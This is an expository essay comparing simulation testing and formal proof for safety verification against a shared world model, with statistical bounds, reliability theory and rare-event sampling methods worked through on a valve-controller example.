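# What a formal proof adds to simulation testing when both use the same world model

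## Checking a system against a world model, by simulation and by proof

Simulation testing and formal proof are two ways to find out whether a system is safe before it acts in the world. Both start from a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings behave. To test by simulation, engineers run the system inside the model many times and count how often something goes wrong. To prove safety, engineers or a program derive from the model and the system's design that a given failure is impossible or has only a small probability, and a machine checks the derivation. Chip designers and aircraft makers have long used both methods.

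*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a three-part scheme for doing the same with AI systems. The world model takes a state and an action and returns what may happen next. The specification states exactly, in the model's terms, what must never happen or must be rare. The verifier works out how well the system meets the specification in the world model. In the formal version of the scheme, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a system with a world model, the verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result falls in a permitted range. This definition doesn't require a proof, so a tool that estimates the number by running ten thousand simulations also counts as a verifier.

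Simulation only requires a model that runs, but a proof requires a model in a form that can be analysed mathematically, and a large learned simulator usually isn't in that form. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents should learn models that both predict well and allow formal analysis, but this is still mostly a research programme. For now, we assume that the developer has one model that serves both purposes.

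### A valve controller with one bad pattern

A controller in a chemical plant reads 30 on/off sensors, then opens a valve or leaves it shut. The sensors can show 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, patterns. The world model allows all of them and determines for each one whether opening the valve would be dangerous. The specification is that the controller never opens the valve when doing so would be dangerous.

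A run is one simulated history of the system in the world model, from a starting state to an end. Here, a run consists only of the model producing a pattern and the controller deciding whether to open the valve. A run that violates the specification is a failure. This controller has a flaw that nobody knows about, which makes it open the valve when it must not on exactly one of the 2^30 patterns. The run with that pattern is a counterexample, a specific run that anyone can replay to see the violation.

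A computer could settle the matter for this controller by trying every pattern in a short time, but real systems have longer runs and far more states, often infinitely many. The example is still useful because its arithmetic is easy and its flaw is the kind on which testing and proof give different results.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who call a system "verified" or "safe to one in a billion" may mean any of these:

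- No case that the model allows is a failure (the universal claim).
- The failure probability is at most some small number ε when cases come from a stated distribution (the distributional claim).
- The failure probability is at most ε for every option that the model leaves open (the worst-case claim).

For the valve controller, the universal claim is false because the bad pattern exists. Whether the distributional claim is true depends on how likely that pattern is. If every pattern is equally likely, the failure probability is 1 in 2^30, slightly under one in a billion, and a developer could truthfully report that figure. But if the sensors show the bad pattern during a certain kind of restart, and the plant goes through that restart once in every thousand runs, the same controller has a failure probability of one in a thousand.

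The worst-case claim also depends on nondeterminism, which means that a model leaves a choice open without giving it a probability. Modellers do this when they have no basis for a probability, and human behaviour is the usual example. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could give each person a set of possible behaviours, and that the verifier should have to check the specification against every behaviour in the set. Their world model therefore returns a set of probability distributions rather than one.

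Suppose ten of the thirty inputs are switches that operators set by hand, and nobody knows how operators choose. The other twenty are ordinary sensors, each equally likely to be on or off. There are 1,024 ways to set the switches. For 1,023 of them, the bad pattern can't occur, so the failure probability is zero. For the remaining setting, it is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. Let ε be one in ten million. If the switches are set at random, the overall failure probability is about a hundredth of ε, so the distributional claim holds. The worst-case claim is false, because the failure probability at the one bad setting is almost ten times ε. If all thirty inputs are open, perhaps because an attacker controls them, one combination makes failure certain, and the worst-case claim is false for any ε below 1.

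Proposals for AI don't always distinguish these three claims. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes systems guaranteed to meet their specification from systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. This separates the universal claim from the other two but doesn't distinguish those two from each other. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is more precise. It calls for a bound on the probability of an unsafe run that holds for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. This worst-case claim is much stronger than a low failure rate in testing.

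### Which of them sampling can support

Sampling can refute the universal claim with a single counterexample, but it can't prove the claim without trying every case. A million random runs of the valve controller would have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of missing the bad pattern. Dalrymple makes the same complaint about the test suites that AI companies run on language models, arguing that a failure is good evidence of a safety problem but a clean result gives very little confidence about prompts that were not in the suite.

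Sampling is well suited to the distributional claim. The standard method is statistical model checking, which draws many random runs from a probabilistic model and computes a statistical bound on the failure probability. Legay and Delahaye (2010) note in *Statistical Model Checking* that the system only has to be executable, so the method works on black boxes and systems with infinitely many states, and that the runs can be done in parallel. When the true probability is very close to the permitted limit, telling the two apart takes an enormous number of runs. In practice, the tester sets a band around the limit within which either verdict is acceptable.

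Simulation gives a bound at a stated confidence, and calling the method "sound" can mislead. A sound verifier generally means one that never calls an unsafe system safe, relative to the model. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a sampling procedure whose intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level requires. At 95 per cent confidence, such a procedure may still be wrong one time in twenty. This guarantee is respectable but weaker. Budde and colleagues surveyed the available software and found that many tools don't meet it, because they rely on textbook approximations that give wrong answers more often than the stated confidence allows. A regulator who receives a simulation result with a confidence level has reason to ask how the developer computed it.

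A proof can also support a distributional claim, by calculating the failure probability from the model rather than estimating it. This is difficult for large systems because the number of states grows explosively with the number of components. Budde and colleagues note that in tool competitions, sampling easily beats exhaustive methods wherever the rules accept an answer that is probably approximately correct.

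The worst-case claim is the hardest to check by simulation. Legay and Delahaye give a "big warning" that the technique does not work on models that combine probabilities with open choices. In the valve controller, for example, whoever writes the simulator has to choose how to set the ten switches. If they flip coins, the result describes the distribution of outcomes for an operator who chooses at random, not the worst an unknown operator could do, and extra runs will not fix this.

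Researchers have since found a partial solution. In a Markov decision process, a model in which some steps are choices and others are chance, the tester can pick the choices during sampling and so gather data on each of them. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. The tester counts how often each transition occurs and uses the counts to compute intervals for the transition probabilities. From these intervals, the tester computes lower and upper bounds on the failure probability under the strategy that produces the most failures. If the bounds are too far apart, the tester samples more and repeats. Kueffner and colleagues also found that most published versions of this procedure have invalid correctness proofs. Those versions allow the full error probability in every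 round, so the total over many rounds can exceed the stated limit. Their replacement uses bounds that stay valid however long sampling continues, and it needs on average a fiftieth of the samples of the previous best tool.

So sampling can support a worst-case claim, at a stated confidence, when the model is finite and the tester can reach every option. The sampling supplies only the probabilities, and an exhaustive calculation over strategies extends the claim to every option. The tester must also know which transitions are possible, or know a minimum probability for those that are. Without either, as Kueffner and colleagues point out, finitely many samples cannot rule out an unseen transition of arbitrarily small probability, and no guarantee over an unlimited time is possible in general. A developer who holds the full model knows which transitions are possible, so the obstacle is more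 likely to be the number of options. With ten open switches on the valve controller, one can sample each of the 1,024 settings separately, but with all thirty inputs open, one has to try every pattern, which amounts to a proof.

### A scale of verifiers

Dalrymple and colleagues place verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The right-hand column below applies the scale to the valve controller.

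| Level | What the verifier does | On the valve controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee | An engineer's opinion |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests | A few patterns that somebody thought of |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests | The same list of patterns for every controller on the market |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random | Random patterns, perhaps with some sensors held fixed |
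| 4 | Black-box fuzzing: picks new inputs in the light of earlier outputs | New patterns that depend on how the valve responded |
| 5 | White-box fuzzing: also looks at the system's internal states | Patterns that exercise unused parts of the controller's code |
| 6 | Samples in a way that would cover every input if it ran for ever | Random patterns without end |
| 7 | Combines level 6 with white-box fuzzing | The same, starting with the most suspicious patterns |
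| 8 | Adds a bound on what remains uncovered after a finite time | A search that keeps count: after 600 million patterns, about 474 million remain |
| 9 | Gives a sound bound on the failure probability, which may be zero | A proof that at most one pattern fails or, after a repair, that none does |
| 10 | Gives a level 9 proof that people can read and check | The same proof on a few pages |

The step from level 7 to level 8 matters most for anyone choosing between simulation and proof. A method at level 6 or 7 gets the right answer in the limit, but nobody can tell how close a particular estimate is to that answer. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that one can't trust any particular estimate from such a method, since it may have missed a whole region where failures occur. More computing makes the estimate more trustworthy, but the amount is unknown until level 8.

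Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need a verifier at "Level 8, 9, or 10". This excludes ordinary testing and fuzzing but allows some sampling. With uniform random draws on the valve controller, for example, anyone can calculate in advance a bound on the chance of missing the bad pattern. After 2^30 draws, with repeats allowed, that chance is still about 37 per cent. Replying to critics in an online comment, Martinez Sune says that the approach needs a bound on the probability of failure rather than a failure rate of zero, and that a procedure which computes the bound with known rates of convergence also counts.

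The line is less clear than the scale suggests. The paper's definition of a guaranteed safe system allows asymptotic guarantees, which seems to readmit levels 6 and 7. Dalrymple's ARIA programme explicitly accepted level 7, provided that the method also searches adversarially for the worst way to settle the choices the model leaves open. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) had taken a stricter position a year earlier. It argued that machine-checkable proof is the only route to controlling very capable AI, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. The label "guaranteed safe" therefore doesn't imply that anyone has proved anything. Readers need to know the level and which of the three claims the guarantee supports, which can't be read off the scale alone.

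Proof takes more work than simulation. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues described proving even fairly simple properties of software as very burdensome because it took specialised human labour, and they hoped that AI would take over much of the work. This has begun to happen. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's restated thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that AI progress was faster than expected and that the programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to building tools that AI agents can use to produce formally verified work at scale. Making proofs easier to produce does not correct errors in the world model, which simulation and proof share. Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the scheme only moves the problem to whether the model matches the world.

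A developer whose system has passed a few million simulated runs can already claim, with some level of confidence, that failures are rare under the distribution those runs were sampled from. What would the developer gain from the extra work of a proof that uses the same model?

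## Working out what a clean set of simulations shows

What a proof adds depends on how much the developer already knows from simulation. Suppose the developer has done n independent runs, all drawn from the same distribution, and every run was clean, meaning that it was not a failure. Let p be the failure probability, which nobody knows. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out every value of p that would have given this result less than a 5 per cent chance. The borderline value satisfies

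(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the borderline value of p is about 3/n. After n clean runs, the failure probability is therefore below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

At 95 per cent confidence, 1.5 million clean runs give an upper bound of 2 in a million on the failure probability. A target of one in a billion needs 3 billion clean runs, or 4.6 billion for 99 per cent confidence. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent therefore takes about half as many runs again, but a target ten times stricter always takes ten times as many.

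The 95 per cent means that a system with a failure probability above 3/n would have had less than one chance in twenty of passing. It is not the chance that p is below 3/n. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, criticise confidence levels of this kind because they leave out how likely the program was to be faulty before testing. Suppose that 99 controllers out of 100 have a failure probability just over the limit and the last one never fails. About five of the 99 will pass by luck, so about five of the six controllers that pass will be over the limit.

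On the valve controller, 1.5 million uniform runs have about a 0.14 per cent chance of meeting the bad pattern, so the developer will almost certainly get a clean result and report a failure probability below 2 in a million. This bound is correct, and even cautious, since the true probability under uniform sampling is some 2,000 times lower. But the clean result is almost no evidence about whether a bad pattern exists, because a flawless controller would always pass and this one passes 99.86 per cent of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the test should put the chance of a flawless controller at 50.03 per cent after it.

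A strict test can also reject systems that meet the target. Under uniform sampling, the valve controller narrowly meets a target of one failure in a billion runs, but 3 billion runs would have about a 94 per cent chance of including its bad pattern. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, a system would need a failure rate about one-sixtieth of the target.

### Whether anyone can do that many runs

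Two papers from 1993 made this arithmetic a standard argument against relying on tests alone for the most critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached the same conclusion by a different argument, which is covered below in the discussion of future runs.

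These figures assume that a test takes as long as the operation it imitates. Butler and Finelli described an exception in which a system receives one input a month and a test of that input takes a tenth of a second, so the same target needs only 16 days of testing. They thought few real-time systems allowed such short tests, but simulation in a world model often does. If a run takes one second of computing, 3 billion runs take 95 years on one processor and 35 days on a thousand. If a run takes an hour, as it might for an AI agent on a long task, a thousand processors need about 340 years to finish them.

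In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and accepted that fast, cheap computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They also said they had never proposed the fixed numerical limit that readers attributed to them, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. They wrote that once the number of runs is no longer the obstacle, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges each result are trustworthy.

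### Three conditions on the bound

The derivation multiplied n equal probabilities, which is valid only if the runs are independent. Suppose a developer gets 1.5 million runs by taking 1,500 starting situations and varying each slightly a thousand times. If the variations never change the verdict, the developer has only 1,500 independent runs, and the bound is 2 in a thousand.

The runs must also come from the distribution that the system will meet in use. In the version of the valve example where a restart produces the bad pattern once in a thousand runs, the failure probability in use is 500 times higher than the 2 in a million that uniform sampling supports. The statistics are valid, but only for the distribution that was sampled. If the developer had included restarts at their true frequency, 3,000 runs would have had a 95 per cent chance of exposing the flaw.

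Getting the distribution right can be a large project. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers built the statistical models that generate simulated encounters between aircraft. For one generation of models, they used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They had to capture how the variables depend on each other, for example that aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster. For new types of aircraft there may be too little data, so modellers have to rely on expert judgement.

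The third condition is that the system hasn't changed since the test. A developer who fixes a failure has a new system, and the earlier clean runs are evidence about it only if the fix did no harm elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be another long period without failures. The same applies to a retrained AI model. The bound for a single system also doesn't apply as it stands when a developer tests many designs and keeps the one that passes.

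Extrapolating from the rate at which fixes improve a program doesn't get around this, because the common bugs turn up first and each further improvement takes longer than the one before. Butler and Finelli tried such an extrapolation with published data on six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the level required for flight, and finding the last of the 23 bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing in real time.

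### Predicting the next runs from the last ones

A regulator usually wants to know whether the system will run without failure for its whole working life, which may include many more runs than the test. Predicting this from a clean test requires a prior, a statement of how plausible each value of p was before the test. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

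Under this prior, the chance that n runs are all clean is the average of (1 − p)^n over all values of p, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance that those n runs and the next N are all clean is 1/(n + N + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next N runs are clean, given that the first n were:

(n + 1) / (n + N + 1)

After a million clean runs, the chance of getting through the next million without a failure is one half. For the next ten million it is about 9 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini derived the equivalent result for continuous operation in 1993, using a prior meant to represent complete ignorance. After a period of clean running, there is an even chance that the system will run for at least as long again before it fails, so an even chance of a billion hours of safe operation requires a billion hours of clean running first. They also showed that someone who wants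 a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe the million-hour figure before testing begins.

The prediction tends to zero as N grows, however large n is, because the prior spreads its probability over a continuous range and gives none to the single value p = 0. Clean runs can shift belief towards smaller failure probabilities, but they can't make p = 0 possible if the prior gave it no probability. Any failure probability above zero makes a failure practically certain over enough runs.

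### The probability of perfection

Some reliability researchers therefore treat zero as a separate possibility. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a system perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure. Within a world model, that is the universal claim. An assessor who can't be sure the claim is true can still give it a probability π, called the probability of perfection. The chance of surviving any number of runs is then at least π, because a perfect system survives them all.

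Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider a system that must handle 10,000 independent demands in its lifetime. An assessor can be 90 per cent sure of no accident by showing either that the failure probability per demand is at most one in 100,000, or that there is a 90 per cent chance that the system has no dangerous faults. The second claim still holds if the system moves to a place where the same demands arrive with different frequencies, whereas the assessor would have to estimate the failure probability again.

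Strigini and Povyakalo then combine the two kinds of evidence. If the system is imperfect, let q be its failure probability. After n clean runs, the chance that the next N are clean is

[π + (1 − π)(1 − q)^(n+N)] / [π + (1 − π)(1 − q)^n]

Since q is unknown, they look for the value that gives the lowest result, and they prove that no other distribution of belief over the possible failure probabilities gives a lower one. The worst q is in the middle, because the test would have exposed a flaw with a large q, and a flaw with a tiny q would hardly matter in future runs. For π = 0.5 and N = n, the worst case is a flaw with a failure probability of about 0.9/n, which has a 41 per cent chance of escaping the test.

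The table gives the chance that all future runs are clean after a large number of clean runs, calculated with this worst-case formula and with the uniform prior.

| Future runs, as a multiple of past clean runs | Uniform prior, no belief in perfection | π = 0.5 | π = 0.9 | Universal claim proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83% | 97% | 100% |
| 10 | 9% | 60% | 93% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 90% | 100% |

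The middle columns fall towards π and level off there. In the last column, a correct exhaustive proof has raised π to 1 within the model, so the assurance it gives does not fall with N or depend on a sampling distribution. Only a proof of the universal claim has this effect. If a proof shows only that the failure probability is at most one in a billion, the risk still grows with the number of runs, and the chance of no failure over 3 billion runs could be as low as 5 per cent.

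A high π obtained from testing without a proof can depend on an assumption about how often flawed systems fail. An assessor who starts with π = 0.5 and spreads the other half uniformly over all failure probabilities will be 99.9999 per cent sure that the system is perfect after a million clean runs. Strigini and Povyakalo call the apparent caution of such a prior deceptive. Under this prior, a flawed system probably fails very often, so even a short clean test seems to rule out flaws. Yet the valve controller would pass the same million-run test 99.9 per cent of the time despite its flaw.

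The difference between few failures and none also matters when engineers combine two systems. Suppose that a complex controller fails on one run in a thousand and a simple backup steps in when it does. If the backup also fails on a small fraction of runs, engineers can't multiply the two fractions, because the runs that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and gave them a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Rushby prove that engineers can instead multiply the controller's failure rate by the probability that the backup is imperfect, as long as both figures are known, because a hard run for the controller doesn't change whether the backup is perfect. If an assessor gives the backup a 99 per cent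 chance of being perfect, the combined failure probability is at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby add another one in 100,000 for causes that could defeat both systems, such as a mistake in the safety requirements.

The weak point of this approach is finding a value for π. Bertolino and Strigini suggest looking at how often similar proofs have missed defects in similar programs, but they found that nobody was collecting the statistics. Littlewood and Strigini made the same complaint in 2011. Even a good record supports only modest confidence. If a method has succeeded in all of its first ten uses and one starts from ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper puts the chance that it succeeds next time at 11 in 12. Littlewood and Rushby also insist that a program with a valid proof can still be imperfect, because the specification may be wrong. The 100 per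 cent in the table is therefore relative to the model and the specification, and an assessor has to use a lower figure for the real world.

A single failure reduces π to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo argue that this matches good practice and is not a sign that the method is fragile. When a supposedly faultless product fails, engineers withdraw it, look for the fault and stop relying on the earlier argument for its safety. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the mathematics to tests in which some runs failed. After such tests, its worst-case prediction tends to zero as the period it covers gets longer, whereas after a clean test it levels off at the lowest probability of perfection that the evidence allows.

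### Where sampling is enough

The formula 3/n contains no term for the size of the system. If the valve controller had 40 sensors instead of 30, there would be 1,024 times as many patterns to cover, but 1.5 million clean runs would still give a bound of 2 in a million. Each run may take more computation in a bigger model, but the same number of runs is enough. Sampling also works on black boxes, so for many AI systems it is the only method that gives any number.

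How useful that number is depends on how often people will use the system. Bertolino and Strigini compare three cases, and the zero-failure bound gives the amount of testing each would need. If the regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a lifetime without failure is at least 90 per cent, the system needs about 28 clean runs for every use in its lifetime.

- A nuclear plant's protection system that has to act twice a year for 30 years faces 60 demands, so about 1,700 clean runs are enough.
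- A flight-critical system on 400 airliners, each flying 300 times a year for 30 years, faces 3.6 million flights and needs about 100 million clean runs.
- A critical system in a million cars, each making 300 trips a year for ten years, faces 3 billion trips and needs about 85 billion clean runs.

For the protection system, a proof would add little to the figure the regulator asked for if the test demands resemble the real ones. Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can feasibly support claims down to about one failure in 10,000 demands, as long as the test cases match operation and the judgement of each result is sound. For the cars, testing at this scale is infeasible unless each run takes very little computation.

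Sampling is also the quickest way to find out that a system is much worse than anyone thinks. Bertolino and Strigini point out that a high probability of perfection doesn't limit how badly a system behaves if it is imperfect. Their examples are the Space Shuttle's software, first delivered with a start-up bug that occurred more than 1% of the time, and the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose defect was certain to destroy the mission. One realistic test would have exposed the Ariane defect, and 300 tests would very probably have exposed the Shuttle's. A developer who plans to attempt a proof still has good reason to run a few thousand simulations first.

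As failures get rarer, from these easily caught ones towards the one-in-a-billion targets, plain sampling needs more and more runs because nearly all of them are uneventful. Katz and colleagues note that if a near collision has a probability of one in a billion, a reliable estimate takes billions of simulated encounters. Engineers in that field therefore often make dangerous encounters more frequent in the simulation and correct the estimate afterwards.

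## Directing simulation towards rare failures

Engineers steer simulations towards failures for different purposes. Some only want a counterexample, and this kind of search is called falsification. Others want to estimate the failure probability, so they have to correct for the steering. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* adds a third goal, finding the most likely failure under the world model. The choice of goal matters most when a search finds no failures. Ten thousand steered runs without a failure don't by themselves put any limit on a system's failure probability, because the 3/n bound doesn't apply to steered runs. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) covers falsification and probability estimation before formal methods.

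### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws runs from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are common. Each failure then gets a weight that undoes the change. If f(x) is the probability of run x in the world model and q(x) is its probability under the proposal, the weight is f(x)/q(x). The estimate from n runs is

failure probability ≈ (1/n) × the sum of f(x)/q(x) over all runs that were failures

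A failure that the proposal makes a thousand times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose the valve controller has a different flaw from the one described earlier. Each of its 30 sensors is faulty on a tenth of runs, independently of the others, and the controller wrongly opens the valve when sensors 1 to 6 are all faulty. The failure probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million, so a thousand plain runs have a 0.1 per cent chance of including a failure.

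The tester now raises the fault rate of those six sensors to 90 per cent. The chance that all six are faulty becomes 0.9^6, or 0.531441, and a thousand runs include about 531 failures. Each of the six faults is now nine times as likely, so every failure has a weight of 1/9^6, or 1/531,441. Adding up 531 of these weights and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated failure probability of about one in a million, with a typical error of about 3 per cent. Plain sampling would need more than a billion runs to be that accurate.

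*Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) gives the formula for the ideal proposal distribution, which produces only failures, in proportion to their probability in the model. Every run then has the same weight, equal to the failure probability, so a single run would be enough. But the formula contains the failure probability, which is what the tester wants to know.

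A usable proposal only has to give nonzero probability to every failure that is possible in the model, a condition that *Metamodel-based importance sampling for the simulation of rare events* (2011) states formally. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the tester repeated the whole test many times.

### Finding a proposal

In the example, the tester knew which sensors to tamper with. A tester can also learn this from the runs by using the cross-entropy method, provided each run has a score for how close it came to failure. Here, the score could be the number of faulty sensors among the first six.

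The tester first draws runs from the world model and keeps roughly the tenth that are closest to failure, those with at least two of the six sensors faulty. Each sensor is faulty in about 36 per cent of these runs, so the tester uses that as the fault rate for the next round. In that round, the runs closest to failure have at least four faulty sensors. The tester refits to them, using weights to correct for the raised rate, and gets a new rate of 67 per cent. In the third round, about one run in eleven is a failure, and the tester can fit the final proposal to these failures. In general, each refit picks the distribution that most closely matches the selected runs, from a family the tester chose in advance. The last step is ordinary importance sampling, so the method estimates a probability. Katz and colleagues describe it as a systematic way to choose a proposal for aircraft encounters,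 where choosing one by hand can be difficult.

Splitting, or subset simulation, breaks the rare event into a series of nested events that are each more frequent, as *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) explains. If F₁, F₂ and so on are stages on the way to a failure F, then

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F given the last stage)

A one-in-a-million failure can sometimes be reached in six stages, each with a probability of one in ten. The tester runs a batch of simulations and keeps the 10% of runs that came closest to failure. The tester then makes small random changes to these runs, accepting a change only if the result is still at least as close to failure, to produce a new batch that has passed the first stage. The tester repeats this until a batch contains failures, then multiplies the fractions from each stage to estimate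 the probability of failure. With a thousand runs per stage, this takes about 6,000 runs. The estimate is less precise than it would be with the same number of independent runs per stage, because the runs in each new batch are variations of a few earlier runs and resemble each other.

### A precise estimate that is far too low

Suppose the controller also opens the valve wrongly when sensors 7 to 11 are all faulty. This takes only five faults, so its probability is one in 100,000, and the total failure probability is about 11 in a million. A tester who doesn't know about this flaw uses the same proposal as before. A thousand runs have about a 1 per cent chance of including a failure from sensors 7 to 11, so the estimate is almost always close to one in a million, typically within about 3 per cent. That is about one eleventh of the true probability, and repeating the test will most likely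 give nearly the same figure.

The proposal meets the formal condition because sensors 7 to 11 keep their natural fault rate and every pattern can occur, so the estimate is unbiased. But in the model, a failure from sensors 7 to 11 usually happens while most of sensors 1 to 6 are working. The proposal almost never produces such a run, and when it does, the run has a very large weight. The average over many tests is right only because a very few of them give results that are far too high.

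Adding more runs helps only slowly. A million steered runs would still have about an 85 per cent chance of giving an estimate close to one in a million. A million plain runs would include about 11 failures and give roughly the right answer. The steered runs would contain about five failures that can't be explained by sensors 1 to 6, but the weights of these failures would nearly always be too small to change the estimate much. An engineer might notice them by looking through the failures, but couldn't from the estimate and its error bar alone.

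Kinnear and DiazDelaO measured the same effect on a standard engineering problem, in which a periodic force shakes two masses on springs of uncertain stiffness. The system fails if the first mass moves too far, which happens in two separate regions of input values, one about three times as probable as the other. They ran each method 100 times. The table shows a version with 100 uncertain inputs, for which 10 million plain samples gave an estimated failure probability of 24.8 in a million.

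| Method | Average estimate, in a million | Spread between repeats, as a share of the average | Simulations per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7.9 | 6% | 16,300 |
| Sequential importance sampling, a relative of splitting with gradual stages | 21.0 | 310% | 10,000 |
| Niching importance sampling | 22.0 | 12% | 18,700 |

The cross-entropy estimates agree closely with each other and are about a third of the true value. The splitting-type method is nearly right on average, but its estimates vary so much that a single one is of little use. Anyone who repeated the test would see from this variation that the estimates were unreliable. On a model of a vehicle's suspension with a failure probability of 1.3 in a million, the splitting-type method found no failures in 100 repeats of about 16,500 simulations each, and so estimated the probability as zero.

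Niching importance sampling, Kinnear and DiazDelaO's own method, starts many separate searches. To test whether two searches have reached different regions, it runs the system at the midpoint between them and treats the regions as separate if the midpoint is further from failure than both ends. The method did much better than the alternatives in these experiments, but the tester has to set a maximum number of starting points, which was ten here. Kinnear and DiazDelaO say that with more important regions than that, their method is almost guaranteed to underestimate the failure probability. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) instead spreads the proposal distribution more widely. In a test with three failure regions, this improved the chance of finding the third, which a narrower proposal missed.

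### Searching without estimating a probability

Testers can also search for unknown failures directly. Adaptive stress testing does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop in which the program chooses at each step how the surroundings behave, such as how sharply another aircraft turns. The simulator applies that choice, lets the system respond, and returns the likelihood of the choice and whether a failure has occurred. The reward depends on both, so over many runs the program learns to steer the simulation towards likely failures.

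In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) used the method of that name to search for the most likely near mid-air collisions with a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. The method can be used without knowing how the system works inside. An extension compares two systems and finds failures that occur in one but not the other, which could help a developer who has just fixed or retrained a system. According to Katz and colleagues, engineers have since used adaptive stress testing on flight management systems, automated driving and large language models.

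The "most likely failure" is only the most likely one that the search found. When *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced an older tree search with deep reinforcement learning, the new search found failures that were more likely, with less effort, so the tree search had missed the most likely one. The method also doesn't estimate the total probability of failure. If runs have discrete probabilities, the probability of the failing run is a lower bound on that total, but it can be far below it. For the controller with two flaws, a good search would return the pattern in which only sensors 7 to 11 are faulty. That exact pattern has a probability of about 0.7 in a million, compared with 11 in a million for all failures together. Finding it would still be useful, because the tester could then include those five sensors in the proposal.

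Coverage-guided fuzzing also only finds failures. The fuzzer starts from a few ordinary inputs and changes them at random. It records which parts of the program each new input runs. If an input reaches a new part, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes.

How well this works depends on how the program is written. The original valve controller fails on one pattern out of 2^30. If its code compares the sensors with the bad pattern one at a time, each match runs a new line of code. A fuzzer that builds on its best input so far can then match the sensors one after another and reach the failure in a few hundred attempts, where random sampling needs about a billion. If the code compares all 30 sensors at once, or if the flaw is somewhere in the weights of a neural network, the fuzzer may be unable to detect that 29 matches are closer to the failure than none. Tests can also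 run every line of a program without trying every combination of values.

Cross-entropy and splitting both need a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* that such methods work poorly when a system reports only pass or fail. They instead fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to predict where failures are. This can work when failures cluster, but when a single bad pattern has no other failures near it, the model has nothing from which to learn its location.

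### Gains measured on automated vehicles

Some of the largest measured gains come from automated driving. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes simulated roads on which the other vehicles normally drive as people do in recorded traffic. At certain moments, a neural network makes one of these vehicles do something dangerous, with a probability the network has learned. The testers then weight each crash by the importance-sampling formula. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because nearly all the training data came from uneventful driving, so Feng and colleagues trained the network only on moments when a crash could soon happen, discarding more than 99 per cent of the time steps.

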